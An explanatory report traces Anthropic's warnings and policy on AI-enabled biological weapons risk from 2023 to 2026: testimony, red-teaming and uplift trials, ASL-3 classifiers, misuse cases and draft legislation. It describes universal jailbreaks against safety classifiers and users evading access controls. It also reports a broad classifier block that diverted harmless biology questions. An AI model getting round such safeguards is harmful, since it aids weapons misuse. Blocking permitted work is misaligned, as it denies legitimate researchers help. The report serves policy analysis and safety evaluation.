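# Anthropic's position on AI-enabled biological risk and who should govern it

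## What did Anthropic warn of in 2023, and what did it ask for?

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that artificial intelligence helps someone make, obtain or use a biological weapon. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has warned of this risk since 2023 and has pressed governments to act. The company was founded in 2021, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan (2023) described it in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* as an AI safety and research company. It also sells the technology it warns about, so outsiders have reason to ask for its evidence.

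Much of the argument depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other sources alone, such as a search engine or a textbook. A model that only repeats information found in any library gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

Governments group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology. A virus can spread by itself far beyond its first target, and the materials and equipment for biological work have become cheaper and easier to get. Anthropic still classes the danger as low-probability and high-impact. Biology is also dual-use, meaning that knowledge that could help an attacker is also useful in medicine and defence, so a developer who removed it from a model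 would also take it away from vaccine researchers.

Two sets of rules could apply to AI-enabled biological risk. AI regulation governs developers and their models, for instance by requiring tests before release. The biosecurity regime governs pathogens, laboratories, DNA orders and outbreaks, whether or not anyone has used AI. Someone with a plan from a chatbot would still need materials and a place to work, and the biosecurity regime would apply to both.

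### The testimony of 25 July 2023

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that in two to three years AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, above all in biology. He wanted the senators to focus on this risk. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) also covers nearer and more distant risks. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. The loss of control over highly autonomous systems was further off, and he thought lawmakers should approach it indirectly.

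His evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. He wrote that certain steps in causing harm with biology take specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. In the study, AI models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this result, he saw a substantial risk that systems two to three years later would supply "all the missing pieces" unless suitable safeguards were in place by then.

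That last clause makes it a forecast about models without safeguards. The condition was soon left out, first by Amodei himself. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), his spoken opening statement has the same forecast without it. The Washington Times (2023) and Fox News both quoted the spoken version. The Washington Times opened its report with AI tools that "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, and Fox News opened with AI that could be "just a few years away" from giving bad actors the means to attack. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) led with the alarm of senators from both parties.

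Near the end of the hearing, Amodei restated the condition more loosely. He told the senators to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and predicted "a really bad time" if nothing by then restrained what people could do with AI. The written wording is the right standard for judging his forecast, and checking it requires testing later models with their safeguards switched off.

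### What the testers did

The day after the hearing, Anthropic reported in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours red teaming its model, which means deliberately attacking it to find out what harmful information it would give. They used a version without the monitoring that covered the public one. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas but more often in others.

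Gryphon Scientific, the firm that did the work, gave more detail in December. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes its head, Rocco Casagrande, as a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that his team had written several dozen questions covering the whole path to a weapon. The team asked each question at least ten times because a model can answer differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least once, and some of the critical ones nearly always.

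Gryphon also tested versions that represented models from several months to a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Based on this, Casagrande made a more urgent forecast than Amodei's. He wrote that if his team had run the tests a year earlier, it would probably have called the risk low, and that if it had run them a year later, it might have found models that could already truly help an attacker.

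### How the extrapolation works

Amodei reached his two to three years by a different route, from the ingredients of AI training. He treated the power of a system as roughly a product of three things:

power ≈ number of chips × speed of each chip × efficiency of the algorithms

Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling about every year. Together, these increase the effective computing power used in training about 6 to 20 times a year, which compounds to 32 to 400 times over two years and about 180 to 8,000 times over three. The range is wide, but even the low end is a large increase, and on that basis Amodei urged Congress to write rules for the models of 2025 and 2026 instead of those that already existed.

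The formula measures what goes into a model, though, and has no term for biology. Extrapolating from it to "all the missing pieces" requires assuming that answers to hard biological questions keep improving with scale, and that they improve on every step, including those where the models of 2023 failed. Gryphon's comparison with older versions and Anthropic's remark that larger models did better both support the first assumption, but the second was a guess, though a reasonable one.

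### The early objections

Outsiders could check very little of this because Anthropic considered the detailed findings too sensitive to publish. Amodei offered senators private briefings. When Semafor asked about the findings that autumn for *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), the company declined to comment further.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) made the fullest complaint in *Propaganda or Science*, after following up the biological citations in a policy paper on open models, which anyone can download and run. 1a3orn asked whether people could easily get the same information elsewhere, and whether a lack of information is what stops them, rather than a lack of materials, equipment or testing. 1a3orn judged Anthropic's statements to be the best of the evidence, but still only "more than zero". Outsiders could not tell, for instance,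 whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same answers on the internet.

Anthropic had partly conceded the first point in its July account, before 1a3orn raised it. It judged that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone, but called the effect "likely small today" and listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. The study had established what the models knew but had not measured uplift. Casagrande said in December that the red teaming could not show that the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or that a model was the best place to get it.

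The research organisation RAND, working with Gryphon, made a first attempt at the missing comparison. It gave some teams the internet and a model from the summer of 2023, gave others only the internet, and had experts score each team's written attack plans. Early on, Casagrande thought the model had helped with the operational side of the plans and made no significant difference to the science, though he warned that few teams had taken part. In its final report, RAND (2024) found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. This is roughly what one would expect from models as unreliable as Amodei had described, and it is not evidence for or against his forecast about later models.

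The second objection is more fundamental, because better models may not remove it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She told Semafor that such work requires several kinds of highly trained specialist and depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn in a laboratory and cannot easily write down. She also distrusted the extrapolation, saying that people tend to project a new technology forward in a straight line and forget the difficulties of those who have to use it.

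Casagrande replied to Semafor that the models were developing extremely fast and already knew more science than he had expected, which does not really answer a point about laboratory skill. A researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, addressed that point more directly in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*. The researcher wrote that newcomers to a laboratory mostly need the sort of advice they would otherwise ask a senior graduate student for, and that a model can give it. Another SecureBio employee defended the secrecy, saying that people in the field often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to share. That may well be true, but it means the public has to trust them.

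Two years later, Anthropic gave its own answer on tacit knowledge, based on a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift from Claude. But everyone did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than many have suggested. This is weak evidence, because the pilot was small and the tasks were easy. The result could also count against the concern about models, since beginners who manage with the internet alone have less need of one. The research group Epoch AI has since said of AI companies' biological tests in general that answering the sceptics will probably take trials in which people do physical work.

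### The three requests

Amodei thought the matter was too urgent to wait for such trials. Anthropic had trained its own model to refuse more harmful requests and had built systems to catch abusive users, but no one else was required to do the same. A bad actor could build a model from scratch, steal one from a company's servers or adapt an open one. So he asked Congress for three things.

Amodei wanted the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to chips to finished models, to preserve the American lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. Because a thief can steal a finished model by copying it, he said the law should hold developers, including Anthropic, to strict cybersecurity standards. He was vaguer about chips. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about limiting or banning components from China, Amodei said he did not know much about that issue and worried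 more about where American products ended up.

The request most relevant to biology was for mandatory safety tests. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary commitments at the White House that included testing. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called these commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Amodei proposed that the law require tests of all new models, at checkpoints during training and again before release, and that developers release only models that pass. He compared this to the treatment of cars and airplanes, and gave priority to testing for misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials. He wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Under questioning, he agreed that someone should be able to recall a model if the tests turned out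 to be wrong, and he did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran the system. Anthropic was still asking for mandatory testing in June 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

Such a system works poorly for open models. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but it loses these controls once others have a copy. Amodei told the senators that the open models then available carried fairly limited risks, but that larger ones were on "a very dangerous path".

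Amodei's remaining request was for money for the science of measurement. He suggested that NIST, the US standards agency, oversee the testing, and he backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public programme that could pay for research on it. He told Blumenthal that regulation without good measurement would be "a rubber stamp". His position was awkward because he was asking Congress to make developers pass tests within two or three years, though by his own account such tests barely existed. He answered that regulators should revise the tests as they learned, as people had to in the early years of flight, and admitted that he did not know the best way to arrange this.

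All three requests concern AI. Amodei proposed no changes to biosecurity law in his written testimony or his spoken answers. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for written questions, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's published record lists no written answers. The hearing was about AI regulation, which must partly explain the omission. Anthropic was also not alone in this focus, since that November the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby also asked Congress to require tests and audits of AI models with significant dual-use risks. Still, if AI makes the necessary knowledge easier to get, the physical barriers matter more, and biosecurity law deals with those. 1a3orn had compared this to atomic bombs, where a government can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. Anthropic has since endorsed DNA synthesis screening, which checks orders for custom DNA and the customers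 who place them.

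## What does Anthropic do about the risk in its own models, and what has it found?

No law imposed the limits on AI models that Amodei had asked Congress to require, so Anthropic limits its models under its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy sets capability thresholds. Once a model reaches one, or Anthropic can no longer show that the model falls well short of it, the company must apply stricter protections. Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under the baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training models to refuse dangerous requests. The next level, ASL-3, adds stronger defences against misuse and theft.

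### The decision of 22 May 2025

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the relevant threshold as the ability to give people with only a basic STEM background substantial help in making, acquiring or using CBRN weapons. A basic STEM background means roughly an undergraduate science degree.

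Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough from this ability to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on tests that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic decided at that point to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it was still assessing whether the model needed them. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried before. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4.

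Anthropic said it didn't wait because it wanted the protections running before it needed them and expected to have to refine them in use. It also kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4, which had made smaller gains, stayed at ASL-2. From the decision alone, then, outsiders can conclude only that Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out the danger in its best model.

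### What the safeguards cover

Most of the new protection against misuse comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers in real time and block those in a prohibited category. To build them, Anthropic wrote rules that sort uses of Claude into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly harmless, and those that may be legitimate but are close to prohibited uses. It then generated artificial examples of all three and trained the classifiers on them. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

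The classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. The experts it consulted thought an attacker would mostly need help over a long period and many exchanges, so one leaked answer matters much less. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks anyway, so it also reviews traffic after the fact, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and works with security firms that look for them on public forums and black markets. When someone finds one, Anthropic aims to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

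The other half of ASL-3 protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who ran a copy elsewhere would face no classifiers. Anthropic put in more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee needs a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. In the standard, Anthropic had expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security, and 5.2% did at launch.

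Anthropic's safeguards are deliberately not designed to stop people from extracting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, or to block jailbreaks that work only on particular questions. Its security measures are also not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who target the company specifically. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level should not add much to the harm such groups can already do, and it expected further testing to confirm this.

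### Written plans and laboratory work

Anthropic has since run several controlled trials that make the comparison with the internet its 2023 study lacked. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, so that the trials would measure the most the model could do. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

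People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. RAND found no significant difference with a similar design in 2023, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models. That is probably right, though the evidence comes from the company that sells the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists these trials, along with expert red teaming and tests of virology knowledge, as grounds for the ASL-3 decision.

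*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests done on a computer. Novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On a test of virology problems, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. These are large gains, but even with AI the novices got most of the answers wrong.

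Laboratory work gave a much less dramatic result. Anthropic's own pilot had been too small to be conclusive, and in September 2025 the company said it was co-sponsoring a larger study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published the following February, may be the report of that study. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They got safety training, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

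Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked at higher rates than the internet group. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.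 Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The two kinds of trial may disagree because they count different things as success. The quality of the models probably isn't the reason, since both tested leading models from 2025 without their classifiers. Someone drafting a plan succeeds by writing down the right steps, and language models are good at writing. An expert takes off marks for a mistake in the plan, but in a laboratory the same mistake can ruin days of work, and a novice may not know which instruction was wrong. When participants had to choose their materials for one task, for example, the AI group sent in its first requests faster but asked for the right materials about as often as the internet group, because the models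 frequently gave wrong answers. Finishing also requires every step to go right, so doing better at most steps may barely change how many people finish.

Each design also leaves out part of the risk. The planning trials covered the path to a weapon but involved no laboratory work. The laboratory trial covered only some of the stages and lasted eight weeks, and a determined attacker might have longer.

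### Fable 5 and the cost of blocking biology

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under a revised RSP, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping with known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For new kinds of weapon, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced groups make new weapons, or give novices enough help to do so.

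Four months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* (pharmaphorum) describes it as the first public model based on Mythos 5, which Anthropic had held back as too risky. HLTH (2026) reported that Fable 5's classifiers flagged almost every biology question and sent it to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a very broad block let the company release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for precise classifiers. The company wanted a block because its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. For Opus 4, it had said only that it could not rule such help out. It also wrote that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could speed up state weapons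 programmes. This undercut an assumption it had made only a year earlier, when it left the most capable state hackers out of its security standard because it thought a model would add little to what they could do.

The block also caught many harmless questions, such as those about symptoms or lab results. pharmaphorum reported a swift backlash from AI researchers, and Anthropic said it had known the launch would frustrate legitimate biology users. On 7 August it introduced a rewritten classifier that, in its own tests, cut these diversions by about 85%. Health questions, biology classes and clinical tasks benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the change helped the biologists who had most to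 gain from the model. Later that month, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it would offer research projects up to $50,000 in credits but keep limits on biology and chemistry work for the time being.

Anthropic offers these researchers trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. Life scientists can now apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program for models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system. Vetted organisations get Mythos, and by default Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the vetted one 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the average score only slightly. The effect on virologists could be larger if most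 of the blocked questions come from virology.

Outsiders still have to take much of the underlying risk assessment on trust. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological risk for the previous Mythos model relies largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of that model to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic's red teaming in 2023.

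### Five cases from the September 2026 threat report

Tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, but they do not show whether anyone is trying to misuse it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some evidence on that question, describing five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists who had evaded the controls that block access from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and withheld the names of people, institutions and countries. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

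In two of the cases, the classifiers worked roughly as Anthropic intended. In the first, they blocked requests for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would enhance a mosquito-borne virus. The people who had arranged the access returned within days of the ban and used more permissive models for what Claude refused, and Claude later gave editorial help with the same research. In the other, a bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical.

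The classifiers mostly allowed the work in the other three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, which doesn't include new compounds that might become either a painkiller or a poison.

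Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because nobody can reliably tell what a user intends from highly technical questions. It now thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities. The cases support the first claim better than the second, because vetting means judging people and institutions instead of questions, which can be just as hard. The bird flu researcher, for example, worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context.

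Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, warned the physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can tell from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military institutes, including American ones, also study infectious diseases to protect troops. Koblentz acknowledged that evading Anthropic's controls could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, but said it could equally reflect scientists wanting the best tools for their careers. He would want to see publication records, funding and other evidence about the country before judging.

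Anthropic's wider search fits his caution. It examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some press coverage overstated how effective the safeguards were. According to the subtitle of Gounder's article, Anthropic "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats", but in three of the five cases most of the work was not blocked.

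### The 2023 forecast against this record

The five cases provide little evidence about Amodei's forecast that models without safeguards might supply "all the missing pieces", because they involve trained scientists with laboratories, who already have most of what a novice lacks. The two to three years his forecast covered ended in July 2026. He forecast only a risk, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong.

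He was fairly accurate about the timing. Two years after his testimony, people using Opus 4 without safeguards wrote much better plans than people with only the internet, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help novices. Shortly before the three years were up, Anthropic released a model that it believed could give an attacker capabilities available nowhere else.

The claim about "all the missing pieces" has much less support. In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, models without classifiers made no significant difference to how many novices finished, and they often gave wrong answers on important steps. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that such work depends on hands-on skill is therefore still reasonable. However, more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, so the barrier is lower for some tasks than for others.

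Fable 5 is about a year newer than the models in that trial and much more capable, so it may do better. The evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's own assessment, and the company has been inconsistent about it. In August it wrote that its tests showed significant uplift. In September it wrote only that, for today's models, "the evidence is no longer certain" and that it could not assure the public that they would not meaningfully help a sophisticated user. Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about the date, but only a laboratory trial of a 2026 model with its safeguards off would show whether he was right about the missing pieces.

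## What does Anthropic want governments to require of AI developers?

Government testing of Anthropic's models is voluntary, as are the company's own safeguards. In August 2024, Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI testers, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the US testers and their British counterparts, now the AI Security Institute, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology and other subjects before its release, which neither body had the power to stop.

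### From transparency to binding rules

In September 2025, two years after Amodei asked Congress to make models pass compulsory tests, Anthropic accepted weaker rules by endorsing California's SB 53. The bill makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments before releasing powerful new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. California can fine a developer that breaks its published commitments, but the bill does not forbid developers to release a dangerous model. In its endorsement, Anthropic said it preferred this approach to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, the state's unsuccessful bill of the year before. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

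Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, said that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Amodei explained the timing in an essay of the same name. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. That argument is reasonable but hard to reconcile with his own testimony of July 2023.

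Amodei's evidence for the change came mostly from hacking. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. His only comment on biological risks was that they "may soon follow".

### What the June framework would require

Anthropic (2026) set out its proposals in the Advanced AI Framework. Part 1 covers AI developers, and Part 2 covers society's defences, such as DNA synthesis screening. A developer falls under Part 1 if it builds models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The training threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53.

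Part 1 lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold includes them.

Developers would test their models for all four risks and publish a summary of the results. Every six months they would also publish a risk report on what their models can do, which threats they are tracking, and how much risk remains after safeguards. The framework would let developers redact whatever could compromise public safety or national security, but Anthropic wants readers of the public version to reach roughly the same conclusion they would reach with all the company's information. This will be difficult for biology, where Anthropic has withheld detailed findings since 2023.

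Each developer would also have six months from the law's passage to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's risk ratings. This rule would address the complaint that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological risk. Anthropic conceded that the field of evaluators is not yet mature and that companies might look for the most lenient one. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

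Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would write the safety framework that it then has to follow. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Anthropic's proposal does not go that far. An agency could punish a developer for lying about its framework or skipping required tests, but Part 1 sets no official standard for how much biological risk is too much, which leaves that decision to developers.

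Anthropic was less definite about blocking models, and offered lawmakers a set of options. In the main one, a government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards on.

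The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model that is already in use.

Lawmakers could limit this power by making the agency go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. They could also forbid it to act on its own view of the risk, so that it could respond only to the four situations above. Anthropic also suggested that the agency treat equally capable models alike and that developers have a quick way to challenge the agency before a judge.

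### One model from test to remedy

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in AI revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so that Part 1 applies. The developer tests the model with safeguards off and finds that it gives novices serious help towards a biological weapon. This finding would not block the release. The developer adds classifiers, rates the remaining risk as low, and releases the model with a system card, which summarises its tests and risks.

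The independent evaluator then finds a universal jailbreak and publishes a review rating the risk as significant, which gives the agency grounds to act. Under the version with court enforcement, the agency sues and might get a temporary order restricting access to the model while the judge considers the case. The developer retrains its classifiers, the evaluator checks them again, and the restriction ends.

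Part 1 requires regular evaluation but does not require it before release, so the public could have the model for months before anyone outside the company finds the flaw. Amodei compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, but that agency must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. If the evaluator missed the jailbreak and the law barred the government agency from making its own assessment, the agency could do nothing about the model, even if government scientists thought it dangerous.

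### The October draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to stop the model. No other agency could suspend the model.

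The model in the example would probably stay on the market under this bill. An evaluator can show that a model helps novices, but showing that one of them is about to attack is much harder, and Anthropic itself describes a biological attack as a low-probability event. A judge might read "imminent" broadly, though nothing reported about the draft would require it. An imminent catastrophe was a reason for the courts to move faster in the June framework, but by October it had become a condition for acting at all.

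A company spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the June framework. The framework included court enforcement as one option, but it did not include the bill's requirement that the risk be imminent.

Safety advocates also had objections beyond the test for blocking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that they preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim pointed out that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

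The bill would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but much of the anger was instead about how hard the bill would make it to stop a model.

Anthropic did have a reason to want a judge involved. Politico reported that over the summer, export controls had shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after a hurried series of phone calls between officials and executives. A company with that experience could sincerely want both strong regulation and protection from arbitrary decisions. But requiring a court order would give it much of that protection, even without requiring proof that mass casualties were imminent.

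### The November essay

Six weeks later, Amodei published what he called an early outline of possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models for biological and other risks. The government could block a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if doing so posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

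Amodei also wanted evaluators working inside every frontier company and limits on how fast AI could be used to improve AI. He now favours slowing the whole industry by having an agency hold back models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, described the combination as close to a licence to train.

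| | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies blocking | Significant risk of catastrophic harm, as found by the developer or evaluator | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| What the government could block | Further releases; in extreme cases, models already in use | Release or use | Releases, and training and use inside the company |
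| Who decides | An agency, possibly only through a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through an administrative process |
| State AI laws | Congress could override a few, if the federal law is strong enough | Congress would override several kinds | States could go further in most areas |

Anthropic asked for a narrower power in October than in June, then for a broader one in November than in either month. The power now covers models that a company never releases, which matters for biology because someone could steal one. However, the November text is an essay, while the October text was a bill that lawmakers could have introduced. If Anthropic's next draft still requires an imminent risk, lawmakers should give the bill more weight than the essay.

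### What Washington has done

President Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful models in early June 2026. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* described it as a pivot towards oversight, at least on national security, and Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step. But the order's review is voluntary, so the developer in the example could decline it and keep selling its model.

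A binding law would have to come from Congress. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that Cruz said would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". In mid-September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were debating a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) added that the draft would override state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In October, Politico reported that the senators were still negotiating and faced opposition from Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety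 groups, who wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

Anthropic reportedly contributed to the delay. Newsquawk, relaying anonymous sources from the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with the company had put a nearly finished agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their risks publicly, which would have made the bill stricter. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek court orders (injunctions) to stop a model, and removing that power would have weakened the bill. This objection is consistent with the October draft but fits poorly with the November essay.

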